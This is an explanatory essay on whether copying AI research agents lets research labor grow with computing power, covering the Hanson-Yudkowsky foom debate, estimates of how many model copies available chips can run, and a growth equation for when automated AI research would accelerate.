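# Copyable AI researchers and a research labor supply that scales with computing power

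## The claim that self-improving AI is ordinary research, and the reply from copying

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable AI system, which then helps build the next. The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

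Skeptics argue that AI improving AI is nothing new. Engineers design computer chips on machines that run on the previous generation of chips, programmers use software to write software, and firms spend the revenue from one product on research for the next. These are all self-improvement of a sort, and so far they have produced growth, but not explosive growth. The main reply is that AI researchers can be copied. A human researcher takes more than two decades to raise and educate, but a company with one AI system that can do research can have a second as soon as it has the chips to run it.

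A current AI model is a very large table of numbers. Training is the expensive process in which computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the model does well on huge amounts of text and practice problems. Running the model means applying the finished numbers to a new task, which takes far fewer chips. The developer can load the same numbers onto many sets of chips at once, and each running instance is a separate copy with the skills of the original and its own work to do. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor, so it can work through the many steps of a task without a person prompting each one. An agent that writes code, launches an experiment and interprets the results supplies research labor, which is the thinking work that goes into research, whether humans or machines do it.

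### Hanson's case from tools and firms

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Their posts and other participants' comments make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

Hanson opened with the post "Fund UberTool?", which asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering an invented company. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that help improve one another: tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each better version to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson granted that such cycles are real and contribute to growth. But he wrote that favorable bursts of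 mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He had in mind the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In "Engelbart as UberTool?" Hanson asked whether this wasn't a perfect setting for a takeoff. No takeoff followed, and after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed. Hanson explained in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that an effective tool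 requires thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why it is reasonable to expect a small team of AI minds to carry out the UberTool plan if the plan is otherwise unreasonable.

One failed laboratory can't settle that question, but it does show that a loop among tools is not enough for a runaway, even when very able people understand the loop and work on it deliberately. The case doesn't test a loop that also adds researchers, because Engelbart's team stayed the same size however much it improved its tools. Yudkowsky's reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", notes that Engelbart had imagined how someone as clever as himself would use computers, but that there was only one Engelbart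 and computers could not make other people as clever.

### Rewriting a mind and copying one

Yudkowsky's main answer was that Engelbart's loop was too weak to sustain itself. He illustrated this in *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Suppose someone runs the compiler on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. It can now look for more speedups in the same time, so a second pass brings the total to 24% and a third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total levels off at 25%.

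Yudkowsky thought the mouse might give its user a 10% advantage on some problems, but people still had to do the rest of the work. Hanson objected to the figure, asking whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky agreed that computers helped a great deal with many tasks, but he cared about how much they helped people make still better tools. He expected little help there, because the hard part of invention happens in the brain, which computers don't improve. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten the share of writing labor spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% shrinks to 2%.

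Yudkowsky ranked the causes of progress by level. At the bottom are particular problems, such as building a bridge. Above them, in ascending order, are knowledge, the methods of science, the brain's own algorithms, and the evolutionary process that produced the brain. A change at one level affects everything below it. People have improved their knowledge and methods enormously while their brains stayed much the same. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that rewrote its own code would change the equivalent of the brain's algorithms, which the computer mouse could not do, and the improved algorithms would then do the next round of rewriting. Hanson did not see why only this should be called recursion, since many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could deliberately change.

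Copying played a much smaller part in Yudkowsky's case. He came closest to it in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he began by explaining what a strong feedback is. A man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond paying $500 a year now earns $100,500, and that is the end of it. Only if he keeps reinvesting the proceeds do his earnings compound. Yudkowsky then took up the objection that chip engineers already use computers, so that progress in chips is already recursive. Give Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, he proposed, in sealed boxes so that they can't study the technology. How much faster would the next doubling arrive? He guessed that it might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, since computing power was not what held the engineers back. (He added that he didn't work at Intel and was open to correction.)

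Yudkowsky then changed one assumption and supposed that the engineers were software running on the chips they design. Faster chips would then make the engineers faster, so they would need less calendar time to design the next chips, and growth would become faster than exponential. He remarked that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips." But if returns diminish enough, the loop still ends up slower than the original process.

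That thought experiment contains most of what is needed for the later argument from copying, but its author called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said it left out the interesting part of the problem, which was smarter minds. He was even more skeptical about the value of numbers, writing in the same post that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored both men's predictions, quotes his ranking from the collected debate, in which the quantity of minds matters less than their size and speed, and those matter less than their quality.

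Carl Shulman, another participant, did press the point about copying in the comments on Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom." He said that a project able to copy expert minds would go from thousands of experts it might hire to millions who shared its aims. Hanson had said that he expected very hard problems, based on his own experience of AI research. Shulman asked whether they would stay hard for a researcher who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky said that Shulman had covered much of what needed saying, but he considered a world of copied humans "just more of the same but faster." To him, the important point was that anyone able to make such minds a thousand times more efficient could also upgrade them.

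Rewriting and copying can fail for different reasons. Rewriting needs an AI that understands intelligence well enough to find large improvements in its own design, and nobody knows how many such improvements exist. Copying would work with an AI no better than a competent human researcher, provided that there are enough chips and that more researchers are useful.

### Hanson on copied minds

Although Hanson was the skeptic, he had worked out the economics of copying in the most detail, fourteen years before the debate. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is about uploads, also known as emulations or "ems", which are software models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as the originals would. Hanson supposed that engineers might build uploads before they understood intelligence, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works.

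Copies of an upload can start work at once, without growing up or going to school, so their number can increase as fast as factories can build the hardware and someone can pay for it. In Hanson's example, a single uploaded contract lawyer is willing to make copies of herself whenever a copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She and her copies keep copying until the wages of contract lawyers fall close to that minimum. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs, but the total number of lawyers rises, and a large share of them are her copies. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson later gave the general rule: the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete. A million dollars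 of training, spread over a million copies, adds one dollar to the cost of each.

But he warned in the same 1994 essay that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could put it at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity. Research presumably depends on creativity too.

In the scenario of "Emulations Go Foom", the first working emulation is very expensive to run, so its makers look for shortcuts. They quickly cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings become hard to find. Once a copy costs less than the wage of the person it can replace, sales begin, and owners put their fastest emulations to work on improving chips and the emulation process. The whole economy speeds up. In a later post, quoted in the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson writes that after a transition that is most likely to come from AI, world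 output might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

Hanson expected no single project to get far ahead of the rest, partly because he could not imagine many different ways to make an emulation, so he thought rivals would follow within a year or so. He also argued that information leaks between companies, that most savings come from many small discoveries that no one team makes alone, and that even the leader depends on suppliers, distributors and regulators. The leader would also be tempted to enter the market early for the revenue from selling emulations, even at the risk of leaking more. Shulman replied that copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person could keep secrets and act together in a way no human organization can. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

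These reasons all concern who gets ahead and leave open how fast research would go. Someone could accept them all and still expect research labor to multiply at an unprecedented rate. Hanson uses "ordinary" to mean that growth follows the pattern of earlier economic transitions, with gains spread across many firms, which is compatible with very fast growth.

AI models arrived and brain emulations did not, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts in Yudkowsky's favor. It counts in Hanson's favor that methods have spread readily from one AI project to another, and that progress has depended on large amounts of computing power much more than Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's economics carries over to AI models reasonably well, because a copy of a trained model, like a copy of an emulation, is ready to work at once, and the training cost is spread over all the copies. But his economics also assumes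 that the copies do research well, which is true by definition for an emulation of a good researcher but has to be shown for an AI model.

### Why human research labor grows slowly

The argument from copying relies heavily on a contrast with human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. People born this year will not finish doctorates until the 2050s. A country can add researchers sooner by drawing students and workers from other fields or by recruiting abroad, but each recruit still needs years of training, and recruits from abroad add to the world total only if they would not otherwise have done research. Talent is also scarce. If the people best suited to a field already work in it, the next thousand will contribute less on average. Higher salaries alone do little to increase the supply of researchers in the short run, since much of the money goes to existing researchers.

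The research workforce has grown quickly compared with populations but slowly compared with computing power. According to UNESCO's 2021 *Science Report*, the number of researchers worldwide rose 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, or a little over 3% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) covers a much longer period, dividing American research spending by the wages of skilled workers to approximate a headcount. By that measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 4.3% a year, doubling every sixteen years.

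Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of the American economy grew no faster with 23 times the research effort, and if anything grew more slowly. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same tendency in crop yields and medical research. Steady progress has therefore needed a research workforce that keeps growing.

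The growth of the research workforce can support either side of the argument. If progress depends on a growing supply of researchers, and people can double that supply only every decade or two, then a supply that doubles in months would be a very big change. But a workforce can also grow without speeding up progress. The number of chip researchers grew roughly 7% a year for four decades, while the rate of improvement in chips stayed constant. Copies of an AI researcher would face the same rising difficulty, and would use up the easier discoveries sooner.

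### The argument from copying, step by step

The reply to the skeptics comes down to seven premises:

1. AI systems can do the thinking work of AI research about as well as the people who do it now.
2. A developer that has one such system can run as many copies as its computing power allows, and each copy starts with the full skill of the original.
3. The copies' research makes it possible to run more copies, or faster or better ones, for instance by cutting the computing power that each one needs.
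4. Human research has no comparably quick route from a discovery to a larger supply of trained researchers, and neither firms nor whole economies have supplied one.
5. Additional copies add to what the others find and don't just repeat their work.
6. The other things that research needs, above all computing power for experiments, do not hold the copies back.
7. Each round of research enlarges the supply of research labor by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

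If all seven are true, AI research speeds up with each round without more human effort, and ordinary research and development is a poor guide to it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* defends a particularly demanding version, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and the acceleration must come from better software alone.

The argument can also be partly right. If developers can copy AI systems that do research, but the research doesn't lead to more copies, the AI research workforce gets one large increase, and progress then depends on how fast people build chips. If the research does lead to more copies, but the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the workforce, progress might still be much quicker than with human researchers for some time, though it would gradually slow.

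## How computing power becomes research labor

The second premise is that a developer can run as many copies as its computing power allows. A short calculation gives that number, although some of its inputs are very uncertain.

The numbers that make up a trained model, called its parameters or weights, cost almost nothing to copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, take up 500 gigabytes in a compressed format, so a laptop could store them. But a copy does research only while chips are running it, and it takes up a share of those chips for as long as it runs. AI developers call computing power "compute" and count it in chips or in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Inference compute, the part used to run trained models, supplies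 AI research labor.

The number of copies is then:

number of copies = software efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute that one copy needs

Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a fixed amount of compute yields with current methods. It is set to 1 today, and the last term is the compute a copy needs with today's methods. If researchers find a way to run an equally good model with half the operations, software efficiency rises to 2 and the same chips run twice as many copies. Buying twice as many chips would also double the number of copies.

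### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and then uses the whole training cluster to run copies of it. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word. Producing one token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, because the chips must also work out how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the token.

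A cluster that trains a model with P parameters on D tokens in time T performs 6 × P × D operations. Generating a token takes 2 × P operations, so the same cluster can generate 3D tokens in time T. The size of the model cancels out because a bigger model takes more computing power to run, but its developer also needed a bigger cluster to train it.

A cluster that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days can use that model to generate 45 trillion tokens in the same time, or about 5.8 million per second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, the cluster can run about 115,000 copies at once.

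Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had earlier done a similar calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. As *Counting AGIs* recounts it, Davidson spread 3 × 10²⁵ training operations over 115 days, which gives 3 × 10¹⁸ per second, and divided by 10¹² operations per token. The result was 3 million tokens per second. He counted every 10 tokens per second as one human-equivalent and arrived at 300,000 copies. (At that slower speed, the cluster in the example above would run about 580,000.)

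Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation of models. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times the training compute, but only ten times the compute per token when it runs. That would mean 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 500 billion Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. So each copy of GPT-5 probably needs much less compute than Davidson expected.

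### Memory, long contexts and reinforcement learning

The example overstates the number of copies because it assumes that chips are as productive when they generate text as when they train. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed in training, while Epoch AI estimates only 5% to 30% for running models. If both are right, the example yields between 14,000 and 87,000 copies instead of 115,000.

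The main cause is memory. In training, the chips process many tokens at the same time. But a model writes one token after another, since each depends on the ones before it, and for every new token the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again. The fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processors wait. Developers reduce the waste by running many copies together: the chips fetch the parameters once and use them to write one token for each copy. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 and found that a single fetch of all the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. On fairly short requests, the rack's total output keeps rising until it serves about 870 at once. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra requests only slow the others down. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The 2 and the 6 then apply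 to the parameters in use, but the full set still has to sit in memory.)

Each copy also needs its own memory. The chips store intermediate results for everything the copy has read and written so far (its context) and read them back for every new token. A copy with a long context therefore needs more memory, more data transfer and more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated how much text a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce on the world's stock of two recent types of Nvidia chip, which together made up about 40% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, one fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input.

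An agent that spends hours in a large body of code is much closer to the second case. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long-context agent work now makes up most of the traffic on commercial systems. But the lower figure is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process all 128,000 tokens afresh for every thousand they write, while an agent can keep the stored results from one step to the next. In the workload that Quilici and colleagues published, chips could reuse more than 95% of those results.

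The example also treats training as one pass over a fixed body of text. Developers now follow that pass with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Dean guessed that half of a leading developer's training compute would go to these later stages in 2025, and more after that. The example doesn't count that compute, so a developer has more chips for running copies than the 3D-token estimate implies. But reinforcement learning also trains models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each piece of work takes more tokens. A developer may therefore be able to run more copies than in the example, with each copy finishing less work per hour.

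### More copies or faster ones

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Dean calculated both extremes for a thousand chips of a hypothetical 2027 design, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. In the first, each chip holds all the parameters and runs as many copies as fit in its memory. The thousand chips then run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens per second. In the second, groups of ten chips run the model together, and each group runs only ten copies. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens per second.

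So if the developer makes the copies thirty times as fast, it can run only one for every 440 it could have run at the slower speed. Total output also falls, from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because fetching the parameters takes the same time whether ten copies or hundreds use them. One fast copy will still finish a long proof sooner if each step depends on the last, because adding slow copies does little to speed up such work. Many slow copies would be better for checking a thousand unrelated ideas. Dean supposed that a developer would value speed and number of copies about equally and choose a speed in between.

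### What a developer can do with copies but not with employees

A new copy doesn't need years of training. It has to read about the project it is joining, but it can do this quickly because chips can process all of that text in parallel.

The developer can also choose which AI researcher to duplicate, by testing several versions of a model and running copies of only the one that does the best research. A company can't assign its best human researcher to two projects full-time.

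Each copy of an AI agent can work all 168 hours of the week. A full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that never stops supplies the working hours of about 4.2 employees. Li and Bye (2026) convert agents into workers at about this rate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

A developer can also enlarge or shrink this workforce within minutes, which no employer can do with people. It could put a thousand copies on a problem in the morning and a hundred thousand in the afternoon, then remove them all by evening. But it can only use chips it already has, and chips running research copies are not serving customers or running experiments. Customer demand for chips is currently high. Epoch AI estimated from rough indicators, such as the number of tokens Google processes, that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a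 given model grows about 3.4-fold.

### The cost of a copy's working day

Comparing a copy's cost with a salary requires an estimate of how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, which comes to about 240,000 tokens. The second uses software tasks for which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has figures on how long people take. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

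At 50 tokens per second, a copy would match a person's day in about 80 minutes by the first measure and in 4.5 to 44 hours by the second. A copy can write much faster than a person thinks and still take longer than that person to finish the same work.

Epoch AI priced the one-hour task at $1 to $10, assuming $10 per million tokens, and compared that with the $50 to $100 a software engineer might earn in an hour. Over an eight-hour day, the copy would cost $8 to $80 and the engineer would earn $400 to $800. AI researchers can earn much more, which would widen the gap if the copy can do their work.

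More expensive models and long contexts reduce the saving again. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would pay for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, along with the input. At that rate, a working day at the top of the METR-based range would cost $480, about as much as the cheaper engineer. Depending on the model and the task, AI labor could therefore cost anywhere from a hundredth as much as an engineer to about the same.

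These are the prices customers pay. A developer doesn't charge itself for using its own model, but it gives up whatever the same chips could have earned. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the cost of the hardware. They took a common guess at the brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and calculated that matching it would require about $15,000 of machine learning hardware. Once bought, that hardware could do a worker's job for years, assuming AI software as efficient as the brain. Nobody knows how close current software is to that.

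The cost of using AI for work of a fixed difficulty is falling very fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the decline at about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of the best available model falls more slowly, if at all, because developers keep replacing it with a more demanding one. A developer that wants the strongest model to do its research therefore can't count on the full 13-fold saving.

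### Estimates of the AI workforce

Epoch AI used the same two measures of a working day to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI seemed to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024) and to use 44% of its compute to run models. GPT-5 was probably producing about 19 trillion tokens per day. If a day of human thinking is 240,000 tokens, that equals 80 million workers. Using the METR tasks to measure a working day instead gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two measures into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

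The interval is that wide mostly because so little is known about how many tokens replace a day of human work. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the brain's estimated speed gives only about 100,000 workers. All of these figures cover only tasks that the AI could already do, and Epoch AI said explicitly that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people. Still, it estimated that the leading AI developers employed around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers, so even the bottom of the interval was forty times their combined staff.

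Li and Bye later estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could run. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then calculated how many chips there could be and how many agents each could run. With today's most capable models, agents running nonstop would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Epoch AI puts the number running at once at 33 to 171 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the remaining uncertainty about hardware. Li and Bye also note that slow data center construction could delay the use of some chips.

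The best-known figures come from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They thought that was the single most likely year, although their median forecasts were later. The scenario's numbers come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast*. In early 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each. By the end of the year, it runs 600,000 at 430 tokens per second each, using 6% of its compute. To get there, the company designs its own chips for running models, and its researchers fit greater ability into a model a fifth of the size. Dean called the division of the company's compute "a best guess not an informed forecast."

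The scenario's number of copies is reasonable by the later estimate. Dean puts the leading company's share of the world's compute at 15% to 20% at the end of 2027. If the company devoted 6% of its compute to research labor, Li and Bye's range would imply about 300,000 to 2 million agents. The assumptions about the copies' speed and especially their ability are more questionable, since the scenario has them far surpassing the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

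### How fast the supply of compute grows

Human research effort in the United States took about sixteen years to double, by the measure in the previous section. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added to the world each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may since have slowed a little more, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could be only a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in the data.

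Growth in raw compute may also understate how fast the supply of copies is growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run agents with an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about fourfold growth per year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of all the AI compute running at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch AI knows approximately how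 many chips manufacturers had sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not how many were already running.

Epoch AI's *Publications* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world supply only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which added no chips to the world supply. If a developer's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share rises by a third each year. Starting from 12%, it would need more than the whole world supply in less than eight years, and its rivals want the same chips. Epoch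 AI considered two developers that together begin with 20% and grow at this pace. They would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, neither could grow much faster than the world supply except by taking chips from the other.

Chip manufacturing has a similar reserve that will run out. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins them. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025. They can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so manufacturers have to build new production lines. Processors were much easier to get. Dean estimated that in 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Dean expected the total area of AI chips produced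 to grow 1.65-fold per year until 2027, then about 1.25-fold per year because AI would already be using so much of TSMC's capacity. Better designs increase computing power by about a further 1.35-fold per year, on the historical trend. Dean's overall forecast, which put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, has held up fairly well so far.

Electricity looks less restrictive for the next year or two. AI computing drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dean projected about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, up from 1.9. Power may matter more later. When *Counting AGIs* ran Epoch AI's published model of the limits on the largest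 possible training runs, power became the tightest constraint from 2030.

Finance may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion per year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. In June, it found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. Once the leading developers have taken most of the available compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Spending that doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

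Even if investment stayed flat, the number of copies would keep growing for years, because new chips would arrive faster than old ones wore out and each generation would do more computation per dollar. But chip production and budgets would then limit how fast the AI workforce grew, unless more efficient software made up for the slower growth in hardware.

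## How research output can enlarge the research workforce

More efficient software can make up for slower growth in hardware, and AI researchers can write that software themselves. If 100,000 copies find a way to halve the operations that each of them needs, the same chips can run 200,000 copies to look for further efficiency gains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls such gains "population growth for AI labor." *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems.

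A loop of this kind can speed up or die away. Which of the two happens depends on how much harder each saving is to find than the one before. Economists have an equation for this, and the easiest way to understand it is to assume at first that AI can do every research task, so that the copies never wait for people. (If people still have to do some of the tasks, the loop is weaker.)

### The research equation

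The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, meaning everything researchers have learned about making AI work better, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is research labor, and the constant δ converts it into progress. The exponent λ sets the duplication penalty. Doubling monthly progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

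The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ ÷ A^β

Each time A doubles, the same team achieves half the previous growth rate if β is 1, or a quarter if β is 2.

With human researchers, R grows at a rate n that depends on births, universities and hiring. Better AI technology doesn't produce more people, so there is no feedback from A to R. A can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace, which happens when A grows at the rate λn/β. With the 4.3% annual growth of American research effort, λ = 1 and β = 2, A grows by a little over 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, A still rises, but more and more slowly.

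Research labor at leading AI developers has recently grown much faster than 4.3% a year. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The developers achieved this by drawing people from elsewhere, which can't go on for long. They employed roughly 10,000 people in 2025, and eight more years at that pace would require almost 10 million.

### Copies on a fixed stock of chips

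Now let copies do the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount of research labor then depends on software efficiency, which rises with A. The exponent η gives the strength of that link: when A rises by 1%, software efficiency rises by η%. Research labor is therefore proportional to A^η, and substituting this for R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λη − β)

A rise in A now adds researchers, which raises the growth rate through λη, but it also uses up easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate through β. Growth accelerates if λη is larger than β, which means r = λη/β is above one. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last.

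Nobody can measure η or β separately, because A has no natural unit. But r corresponds to an observable quantity, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Economists call this the returns to research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use it in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* to explain why the threshold is one. Suppose copies have done 1,000 years of research in total. They need another 1,000 years to double that, and then another 2,000 to double it again. The second doubling takes less calendar time than the first only if the workforce has more than doubled in between.

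Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λη) times as long as the one before. If λ and η are both 1, A is software efficiency and r is 1/β. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last at r = 2, and 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 3.3 years at r = 2 and about 53 years at r = 0.7.

Even a loop that is too weak to accelerate progress can keep it from stalling. With the same β but a workforce of fixed size, each doubling would take 2.7 times as long as the last, and ten doublings would take almost 12,000 years.

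These examples also assume that copies never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), so they show the loop at its fastest. The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, and λη determines how strongly. If λη is 0.3 and r is still 2, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times. The equation treats λ as constant however large the workforce becomes, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers implausible for very large numbers of researchers.

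Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold differently in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when AI technology rises by 1%, adding up every path through which the technology affects that rate. The strength of a path with several steps is the product of the strengths of its steps. In the notation used here, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through the AI workforce contributes λη. Growth accelerates if the sum is above one, which means λη must be larger than β.

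Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's view that an intelligence explosion would be certain once machines could design their successors. Full automation completes the loop, but the loop may still be too weak to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Copies on a growing stock of chips

Developers are in fact buying more chips every year. If compute grows at rate z, research labor grows for two reasons: there are more chips, and each chip runs more copies. When r is below one, growth in A settles at:

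(λz/β) ÷ (1 − r)

The first part, λz/β, has the same form as the rate with human researchers, but with compute growth in place of human workforce growth. The second part, the feedback, multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − r), which doubles it at r = 0.5.

In one example, compute triples every year, λ and η are 1, and r is 0.5, so β is 2. If research labor grew only as fast as compute, software efficiency would rise 1.73-fold a year. With the feedback, it triples every year, so the AI workforce grows ninefold a year, threefold from extra chips and threefold from better software. A developer that starts at half the final growth rate reaches 75% of it after one year and 90% after two.

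Copying therefore speeds up research in two ways, and in this example the feedback has the smaller effect. A doubles every 33 years when human labor grows 4.3% a year, but every 15 months when labor grows as fast as compute. The feedback shortens this to between seven and eight months. The 4.3% baseline overstates the advantage of copying over recent hiring at AI developers, whose human research labor grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, A would double every 19 months. As long as developers can keep hiring that fast, copies whose number grows only in step with compute would speed up research only moderately.

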